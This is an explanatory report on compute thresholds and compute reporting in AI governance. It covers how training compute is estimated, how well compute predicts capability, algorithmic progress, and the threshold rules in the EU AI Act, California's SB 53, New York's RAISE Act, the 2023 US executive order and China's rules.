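# Compute Reporting and Compute Thresholds in International AI Agreements

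## What are compute thresholds and compute reports?

Compute is the calculation that computer chips do to train, run or study AI models, or the chips themselves. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies, for instance a duty to tell a government about a new model. A compute report is a company's or state's declaration of the compute it owns or has used. The United States set a threshold in a 2023 executive order, and the European Union set one in its 2024 AI Act. Several proposals for international AI agreements build on both thresholds and reports.

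Building an AI model takes skilled people, data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost and send them anywhere, whereas chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating compute on that difference. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Governments can block access to chips, engineers can count the operations used in training, and a few firms dominate production of the chips. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers describe with "scaling laws", so regulators can use the number of operations as a rough proxy for danger.

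The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. Total FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP *per second*, which measures a chip's speed, much as miles per hour measures a car's speed and miles measure how far it has gone. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP.

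Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. Inference compute is the compute used to run the model afterwards, including the extra calculation that newer models do to reason before they answer. Most thresholds so far concern training compute, partly because, as Heim and Koessler stress, a developer can estimate it before training starts and knows it before anyone uses the model.

### Estimating training compute

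A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts little by little. The training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer first makes a forward pass, in which the model produces a prediction. This costs roughly 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Then comes a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, and this costs about twice as much. As Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, explain, that makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

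training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) therefore takes about 6×10^24 FLOP. Running the model requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2×10^11 FLOP per token, so it would have to process about 30 trillion tokens before its inference compute equaled its training compute.

The formula omits some computation, mainly the part that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. For Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, Erben and colleagues found that the simple estimate of 3.8×10^25 FLOP was about 6% below a detailed calculation of 4.06×10^25 FLOP.

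A much bigger error is possible with "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model of this type that has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active at a time, and whose initial training used 23.8 trillion tokens. The formula should count only the active parameters, which gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Counting all 501.3 billion would give 7.2×10^25 FLOP, more than twenty times as much, and would wrongly place the model above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

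### From FLOP to chips and days

The figure can also be calculated from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. In the hardware method, the figure is the number of chips multiplied by the seconds they ran, their theoretical top speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed they achieved in practice.

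The same multiplication converts a threshold into a number of chips running for a number of days, which an inspector could picture. If one chip does 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second during training, a thousand chips do about 3.5×10^22 FLOP in a day and reach 10^24 FLOP after about 29 days. A hundred thousand chips reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

| Training compute | Chips that get there in 29 days | Time on 1,000 chips |
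|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 100 | 3 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 29 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 9½ months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 8 years |

How good is the assumption? NVIDIA lists its H100 chip at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. But a footnote in the NVIDIA datasheet adds that the speed is half that without "sparsity", a feature for networks with a regular pattern of zeros among their parameters. Ordinary training can count on 989 trillion at most, and 4×10^14 is about 40% of that. (Anyone who takes 40% of the headline number instead will overstate the compute by a factor of two.)

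Chips fall well short of their top speed because they wait for data to arrive from memory and because some calculations cannot start until others finish. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 380 to 430 trillion FLOP per second on each H100, or 38–43% utilisation, which is consistent with the assumption used in the table. At that rate, the 3.8×10^25 FLOP of Meta's largest model would keep 16,384 chips busy for about 67 days. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a far smaller run, on 128 chips, that reached 558 trillion, or 56%. Erben and colleagues put the usual range at 20–60%, across which the 29 days in the table could be anything from 20 to 58. Newer chips may not be as much faster in practice as their specifications suggest. Reflection AI reports 18–21% utilisation against a top speed of 2,250 trillion, or 410 to 470 trillion useful FLOP per second.

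### What a threshold triggers and what a report contains

Crossing a threshold can bring a duty to report, a duty to test or a ban. The consequences of misclassifying a model differ greatly among the three. If a reporting threshold catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on paperwork. A duty to test the model for dangerous abilities is more of a burden, but a harmless model should pass, which corrects the mistake. A ban, or compute cap, prohibits all training above the threshold, so no later step can correct a mistake. It prevents developers from building a large model that would be harmless, but still lets them build a small one that is dangerous.

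Heim and Koessler conclude from this kind of reasoning that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and more provisional the duty it triggers should be. They want compute thresholds to work as an "initial filter" that flags models for regulators to examine more closely, and argue that compute alone should generally not decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. On that view, a cap is the hardest of the three uses to defend. Its supporters can answer that testing the finished model is too late if the danger begins during training. Sastry and colleagues' list of possible measures includes a cap that physically limits the connections between chips so that large numbers cannot work on one model. They add that they disagree among themselves about which measures, if any, are desirable.

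Reports also differ in what they cover. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips that each do 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second. If it declared its total compute, other states would know its capacity but not how it was using the chips. It could instead declare a single training run of 10^26 FLOP, which describes one model but accounts for only 29 days of the chips' time. The state may have used the other eleven months of the year to serve customers, run experiments, or do a second, undeclared training run. To account for that time, it would have to declare how much compute it used for training, inference, and research.

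The measures that Sastry and colleagues discuss correspond fairly well to these options. An international register of AI chips would show totals. Reports from developers and cloud companies on their training compute would show individual runs. Workload monitoring designed to protect private data could reveal something about the split between training and serving customers. The split is the most informative of the three and probably the hardest to determine, because the same chips can train a model one day and answer customers' questions the next.

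### Agreeing on how to count

Two parties can report their compute honestly and still produce figures that aren't comparable. Heim and Koessler observed in 2024 that no standard method existed for measuring training compute. Several sets of conventions now exist, which agree on some points but differ by a factor of ten on others.

The largest question is which stages of training count. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it on selected examples and often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that led to success. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total, and that developers repeat it so often that constant re-measuring would be a burden. The largest addition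 they knew of, outside a small robotics model, was 14%.

That argument is weaker now. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on the later stages. For Beam, Reflection AI ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips for four weeks. If each chip did 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, this stage alone took about 10^25 FLOP, three times the pre-training figure. The true number is probably lower, because many of the chips will have been generating attempts, which uses them less efficiently. Still, it is quite possible that Beam falls below 10^25 FLOP if only pre-training counts and above it if the later stages count too. The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the later stages.

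Synthetic data, meaning training material generated by another AI model or by the model itself, raise a similar problem. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate such data, unless they are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues would exclude synthetic data that any developer could reuse and count only data that depend on the state of the model in training, though they concede that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation as something to include. Their example of dependent data comes from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to find each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the compute.

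There is broad agreement that failed runs should not be counted. The European Commission, Erben and colleagues, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* (recommendations from an association of leading AI companies) all leave out experiments and discarded versions because these are not part of the final model. This makes sense for judging a single model, but less sense for learning how hard a rival is working, since a state could use most of its chips for experiments and report none of that compute.

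Conventions differ on how to count compute when developers build on existing models. If a developer combined ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one, the European Commission would count the total, 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model's compute, 10^25 FLOP, because they think the combined model mostly reuses abilities its parts already had. They admit that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute. In distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of an older "parent" model, the European Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the parent.

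The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum currently count every operation as one, whatever the precision of the numbers involved. Erben and colleagues support this by observing that, at the same total FLOP, models trained in a more precise format are only marginally better. Chips run faster with less precise numbers, and NVIDIA lists the H100 as twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a cluster may reach a threshold in half the time after switching to 8-bit training. Experimental networks that use 1-bit numbers and replace most multiplications with additions are harder to count. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula might drop as low as 0.16 for these networks, but they derive that number from energy savings, which is difficult to reconcile with counting all operations alike.

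To save memory, a computer may discard intermediate results and recalculate them when it needs them. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude this recalculation from their compute counts, but a raw log of chip activity would include it. This is one reason the two methods of estimation rarely match exactly. Erben and colleagues compared the methods for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two multiplied together. The European Commission tolerates an error of 30%. Errors of this size do little harm when thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but they are a bigger problem when two states want to know which of them is ahead.

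### Why a state might want to see and to hide

That last question matters in an AI race, where each side gains a great deal by building powerful AI first, and time and money spent on safety can't be spent on getting ahead. A state in a race has good reason to look at its rival's compute figures. It may learn that the rival is secretly speeding up, or be reassured that it has time to be careful. It also has good reason to hide its own figures, since the rival could use them to work out who is ahead and by how much. Sastry and colleagues list estimating other parties' current and future capabilities among the uses of compute figures, and leaking sensitive strategic information among the risks. The same figure can do both. Researchers use formal models of races to study when such knowledge makes competitors more careful and when it makes them more reckless.

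## How well does training compute indicate what a model can do?

A rival's compute figures are only worth studying if they are a reasonable guide to what its models can do. Heim and Koessler break the case for using compute as a guide into three steps. Models trained with more compute have a lower loss, a measure of their errors in predicting text. Models with a lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. Heim and Koessler admit that none of these correlations is perfect and call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". These imperfections compound. If each correlation were 0.8, which is high, and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

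Regulators accept such a rough measure because compute is easy to work with. Sastry and colleagues describe the advantages of chips being physical and countable, and Heim and Koessler point out that compute is hard to manipulate. A developer might adjust a model's score on a particular test without much changing what the model can do, but using less compute with the same methods produces a worse model. Compute also rises with spending. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million and one of 10^25 FLOP about $7 million, so a high threshold exempts start-ups and universities. (They call their rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour optimistic. At that price and 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip, the larger run would cost about $125 million.) A cloud company can also confirm how much compute a customer used without looking at the customer's data or model.

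### From compute to test loss

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that did come next. If p is typically 10%, the loss is about 2.3. Test loss is the loss on text that was not in the training data.

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict the loss from the size of the run. The best known comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses it as a starting point:

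L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless data, because text is never fully predictable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put E at 1.9 for their experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, so even the best possible predictor would typically give the right token a probability of only 15%. The second term is the error due to the model's finite size, and the third is the error due to finite data.

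If α and β are both 0.3, close to what researchers have measured, then ten times as many parameters halve the second term and ten times as many tokens halve the third. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so doing both takes a hundred times the compute. Halving both terms again takes another factor of a hundred. Because returns diminish this fast, a few percent more compute hardly matters, and it makes sense for regulators to set thresholds a factor of ten apart.

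The formula holds for one architecture, one body of text and one way of training. Better data or a better architecture changes the constants. The formula also contains N and D separately, so two runs with the same compute can end with different losses if one of them trains too large a model on too little text. Developers who followed an earlier scaling law, from 2020, would have made this mistake. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting it was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute by 2023, assuming that developers had followed the earlier law. Heim and Koessler point out that the evidence for scaling laws covers only pre-training. The formula does not predict the effects of reinforcement learning or of letting a finished model spend longer on an answer. It also does not predict which tasks the model will be able to do.

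### From loss to capability

The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any dangerous skill. On a few tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, although Heim and Koessler note that even larger models recovered on some of them. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly, partly because the scoring can make steady progress look like a jump. If a problem has ten steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time solves 60%.

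Developers can forecast their own models' performance on tasks fairly well. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes fitting smooth curves to proxy measures from early in a training run and extending them to about four times the compute, with an average normalised error of 0.03. In a separate test on later training stages, ranking a model's saved versions by the proxy measures gave much the same order as ranking them by actual accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But these forecasts require access to versions saved during training, which a foreign government would not have.

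Outsiders have to judge how well compute indicates ability by comparing the compute and test scores of many finished models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, using MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge. They divided the variation in scores into parts due to compute, methods that spread through the field, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to each model. Compute explained 32% of the variation among all the models and 45% among those of ten major developers, but for the best-scoring models, they attribute 80–90% of performance to compute.

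The results are consistent because compute separates the largest models from the great majority quite well, but is a poor way to tell which of two rivals trained with similar amounts of compute is ahead. The best model at the end of the period took nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best at the beginning, and over a gap that wide, other differences hardly matter. In the regression, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. But models with similar compute can differ greatly in how efficiently they use it. Even after allowing for developer and release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. A very efficient model trained with 10^25 FLOP could therefore match a very inefficient one trained with 4×10^26. On a test of competition mathematics,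 the factor was 186.

A second study reaches a compatible result with a broader measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. On that scale, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the return on extra compute, and b represents the quality of the developer's methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which came in several sizes built the same way. Their average estimate was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. A single score can't show every difference between models. Anthropic's models did better than the scale predicted on a programming test and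 worse on one that required understanding images.

Both studies are already dated. Mertens and colleagues' data exclude the "reasoning" models that have led the field since late 2024. Few public compute estimates exist for the leading closed models of 2026, which developers offer as a service without releasing the parameters, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on them.

### From capability to risk

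A model that is good at finding software flaws helps people who repair them as well as people who exploit them. The amount of harm depends on who has access to the model, how many of them want to do damage, and how well prepared their targets are. Heim and Koessler list these among the reasons risk does not follow smoothly from capability. No study has measured the relationship between risk and capability the way Mertens and colleagues measured test scores, because there is no accepted scale of risk.

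Specialised models are an exception to any general rule about compute and capability. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that AI tools for biology, such as those that predict protein structure, take about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models. The 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether this lower threshold makes sense, because data quality matters more for such tools, researchers know little about how they scale, and a low threshold would cover many laboratories.

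### Why a fixed threshold drifts

Each year developers find ways to reach a given level of capability with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26/g^t FLOP after t years. Estimates of g vary widely.

The most widely used figure is 3. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. That is 2.7 times a year, which people round up. The 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to between 1.8 and 6.3 times a year. A later recalculation with updated data, listed in Epoch AI's *The least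 understood driver of AI progress*, widened it to between 1.5 and 64. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI.)

Ho and colleagues get 6 a year by measuring how fast b rises among leading models and dividing by k. Their estimate of k is the weak point because it rests on only three families of four models each. The first two Llama generations give rates of 5 and 4 a year, but the third gives 20, and Ho and colleagues don't know why it is so different.

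*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the commonly cited figures. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict international limits on AI. The analysis uses models from 2023 to 2025 to track how the least compute anyone had used to reach each level of capability fell over time. The median fall across the levels is a factor of 16 per year, and a weighted average gives 60. This "catch-up" progress is the fall in the compute needed to match what another developer has already achieved, so it is the relevant kind for estimating how long a threshold will keep covering a known danger.

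| Basis of the estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Uncertainty | What takes 10^26 FLOP today takes, in two years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× | 1.1×10^25 | 2.4×10^22 to 4.4×10^25 |
| Combined scale of 38 tests | 6× | 1–50× | 2.8×10^24 | 4×10^22 to 10^26 |
| Cheapest models, 2023–2025 | 16× | 2–200× (around the author's own guess of 20×) | 3.9×10^23 | 2.5×10^21 to 2.5×10^25 |
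| Epoch AI's overall guess | 10× | 2–50× | 10^24 | 4×10^22 to 2.5×10^25 |

The ranges are so wide that the central figures are hard to rely on. Epoch AI's piece, written by someone who helped produce some of the estimates, says that its best guess of 10 might change from one day to the next. Part of the problem is a lack of data. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the compute. Taken at face value, that is progress of 5^12, or about 240 million times, a year. Developers may also tune newer models to do well on tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. The developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate statistically. According to Epoch AI, correcting for this could make the rate in one of the main studies up to nine times slower.

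Gundlach and colleagues doubt that a single yearly rate makes sense. They trained small models with older and newer methods and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor at an easy target and 29 times less at a harder one. Its advantage grows with the size of the run. Most of the other improvements they tested each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, at any size. At small scales, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, compared with the 22,000-fold gain estimated in earlier work. If they are right, somebody with a small cluster benefits much less from algorithmic progress than the table suggests. However, their experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, so they had to extrapolate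 by five orders of magnitude to the size of real models.

Mertens and colleagues' data suggest the opposite. In about two years, the compute that major developers needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro (15%, after correcting for guesswork) fell by a factor of 50, from about 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. With smaller developers included, the factor was close to 8,000. The two findings can both be true, because Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested changes in architecture, while real small models also benefit from better data and from the outputs of larger models. If so, some of the progress in small models depends on someone having trained a large model first, and a limit on the largest models would slow that progress too.

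*The Closing Window* (2026) distinguishes two problems that this drift causes. Regulators must keep lowering the threshold to cover the same capability, and eventually the cluster needed becomes too small to monitor. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough, and compute-based rules would no longer work. Long before that, a training run that takes 10^26 FLOP today, or 100,000 chips for a month, would shrink to 10^23 FLOP, or 100 chips for a month. The paper cites rates at which the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The thousandfold drop would take a little over six years at a factor of 3, nearly four years at 6, and two and a half at 16.

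Meanwhile, the largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be one twenty-fifth the size of the largest run in two years. It would then apply to many more models, but a new model as capable as today's best might need only a tenth of the threshold compute, or less.

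Heim and Koessler think the rate of algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a compute threshold may need to fall. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are harmless, or society may get better at defending itself, and either would be a reason to raise the threshold. Another reason is that a low threshold affects a growing number of small companies, although raising it for their sake means accepting more risk. The threshold could also move automatically, for instance by staying a factor of ten below the largest model in existence. That would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but the threshold would rise fivefold each year while the compute needed for any particular dangerous capability fell. A treaty meant to prevent a specific danger would therefore need a threshold that falls over time.

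### What training compute leaves out

A more capable model does not always take more compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact figures are uncertain. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. With k at 0.168, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's training compute to gain those 0.56 points by increasing compute alone (or 16 to 106 times, depending on which Llama generation is used to estimate k).

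Epoch AI attributes this to reinforcement learning. Until 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on everything after it. Then they learned to train models to reason step by step, which let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while the later stages still cost $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and the company was under pressure from competitors.

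Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 to be temporary, and expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5. Without public figures, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did. The estimate for GPT-5 also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A rival who saw only reports of single training runs would have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down.

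Inference compute is a harder problem for thresholds because it is used after training ends. A model with 100 billion parameters does about 2×10^11 FLOP per token, so a 500-token answer takes 10^14 FLOP. If the model instead reasons for 50,000 tokens, and the user has it try a hundred times and keeps the best result, the same question takes 10^18 FLOP. That is ten thousand times as much, but one chip can still do it in about 40 minutes. The user may get a much better answer even though the model's training compute has not changed.

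Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the 2023 US order (since revoked) do not address inference. He argues that training thresholds are still useful for finding models that may be highly capable, but cannot govern what happens to a model after training. Two countries with the same model can therefore have different capabilities if one has far more chips to run it on. That advantage would show up in a declaration of total chips but not in a declaration of training runs.

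Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, makes training compute a less reliable proxy because it can produce capable models with little compute. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early distilled version of a Google language model, kept 97% of the original's capabilities and took 3% of the compute. Since the European Commission does not count the original model's compute, a distilled model can fall well below a threshold that the original exceeds. Developers can use distillation to copy capabilities but not to go beyond the best existing model, so it does more to spread dangerous capabilities than to create them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* suggests that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year.

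### Hooker's criticism and the filter reply

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay, when she was head of the research lab of Cohere, a company that builds language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her case for policymakers. It argues that capability depends on data quality, fine-tuning and new architectures as well as compute, and that small models increasingly beat large ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, outperformed Falcon with 180 billion. It also argues that risk depends heavily on what the training data contain, where people use the model, and how much the developer has done to make it safe. Cohere warns that developers will game the thresholds, regulators will concentrate on large models that may be no more dangerous than small ones, and work on present harms will suffer.

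Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The comparisons are by number of parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of text can take as much compute as a larger one trained on less. Llama 3 is also newer than Falcon, so the example shows that a threshold becomes outdated, which defenders of thresholds accept. It doesn't show that compute made little difference among models built at the same time, and Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that it made a large one. Cohere's claim that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds was doubtful for the European one even in 2024, since Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took almost four times that threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The point about risk has held up better, because a FLOP count doesn't reflect who will use a model or for what.

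Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker criticises thresholds for failing at something they should not be used for. They would use a threshold only as an initial filter, and tests of the model itself would determine what the developer must do. Other fields use similar filters. In the EU, online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users have to assess the risks they pose to society, although the number of users doesn't measure harm. An initial filter has to be inexpensive to apply and available early, and compute meets both requirements.

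However, a filter misses dangerous models below the threshold, and algorithmic progress, reasoning methods and distillation all increase the number of such models. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety margin of about a factor of ten for later improvements to a finished model. They expected that such improvements would not let a model "leapfrog" others with orders of magnitude more pre-training. The tenfold saving that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning methods would use up that whole margin, leaving none for later improvements. The case for using the threshold as a filter therefore holds only if regulators set it low and keep revising it.

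### Other things to measure

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Forecasters often use it to account for algorithmic progress. For instance, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, and rounds the result down to growth of 10 times a year. Effective compute would be troublesome as a legal threshold because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. A run of 2×10^25 FLOP two years from now would have an effective compute, in today's terms, of 1.8×10^26 FLOP if efficiency tripled each year, and 5.1×10^27 FLOP if it rose 16-fold each year. Gundlach and colleagues add that the result depends on which older method is used for comparison. An inspector who wanted a better estimate than an industry-wide average would need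 to know the developer's own methods, which are among its most valuable secrets.

*Capability tests* measure something much closer to what regulators care about. A test of whether a model can help a beginner make a pathogen is informative whatever the model's size, and its result reflects any gains from reasoning, distillation and good data. But a test requires a finished or partly finished model, so it can't provide a warning before training begins. Heim and Koessler also stress that proving a model lacks an ability is difficult, since small changes in a question's wording can change the result. Tests may be more useful for following a whole field. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress and found that their combined scale could detect it within two or three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without a speed-up, so a government would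 need other evidence before acting.

*Thresholds on companies* would apply to a developer as a whole, for example to any that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research, and the duties would cover everything it builds. This suits the way developers now use their chips. Epoch AI infers from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, which no count of final training runs includes. A rule based on total research spending would have captured the growth that was not visible in GPT-5's training run. Such a rule would miss a small company that distils a dangerous model from someone else's, and it would not show which of a large company's models need attention. It could work alongside a training threshold, so that the company's size determines who must report and each model's compute determines which models to test.

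## What do existing rules make developers and governments report?

California and New York set thresholds for both models and companies. Their laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and they place the heaviest duties on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, regardless of company size. China's rules depend on whether a company offers an AI service to the public. The US federal government has had no compute threshold since January 2025.

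The two state laws use compute to determine which developers have to report, but don't make them report how much they used. The European rules require developers to give a regulator that figure.

| Rule | What triggers it | What developers report | Who receives it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | That a model meets the threshold, its training compute, serious incidents | European Commission | The list of models is, the compute figures need not be |
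| California's SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety plans, facts about new models, serious incidents, risks from internal use | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | Plans and model reports are, incident reports are not |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Safety plans, serious incidents | The public and a new state office | Safety plans are |
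| US Executive Order 14110 (2023 to January 2025) | 10^26 FLOP, 10^23 for biological models, or a very large cluster | Training activities, security, test results, size and location of clusters | Federal government | No |
| China's Interim Measures | Offering generative AI to the public | Security assessments and filings before launch; training data if inspectors ask | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | The list of registered services is |

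### The European duty to notify

The AI Act places its strictest requirements for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning that they could do serious damage across the EU. A model falls in this group by default if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (Article 51). The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks (Article 52).

The EU's two-week notification period starts when a model meets the threshold or when the developer learns that it will. The Commission's guidelines expect developers to estimate total training compute before they start pre-training, so the Commission can hear about a very large run before it begins. The notification will come later if a model passes 10^25 FLOP only because of reinforcement learning at the end. Ansari writes that compute rules impose their obligations once a training run is complete, but the EU's obligation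 can start earlier.

The threshold is a presumption that either side can challenge. A developer may argue that its model is exceptionally harmless for its size, and the Commission may add a smaller model to the group if it is capable enough. This is close to the "initial filter" that Heim and Koessler recommend. Developers of models in the group must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

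A notification must include evidence that the model meets the threshold. Developers must also keep technical documentation, which the Commission can demand. An annex to the Act lists what this documentation must contain, including training compute, training time and energy consumption. The Commission publishes a list of the models but has to protect trade secrets. A foreign government reading the list would therefore learn that a model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but not how much more.

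Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four ways developers can try to stay below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging an existing model, and using more inference compute. The Commission adds up the compute of the models that go into a new one, which should catch at least some of the first three. The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a developer if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Neither measure addresses the use of more inference compute.

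The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model to run its own tests, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

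### The American states

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. Its threshold of 10^26 FLOP includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the law covers developers that have started a training run of that size, even if they haven't finished it. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would be above the European threshold but below California's.

Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report when it releases a new model, covering details such as the model's intended uses. It must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the office regular summaries of any assessment of the risks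 from using their models internally. These summaries matter because a developer may use a model for months before releasing it. None of these documents has to include a FLOP figure.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, little more than 1% of Heim and Koessler's estimate of the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run, so a developer may well worry more about bad publicity.

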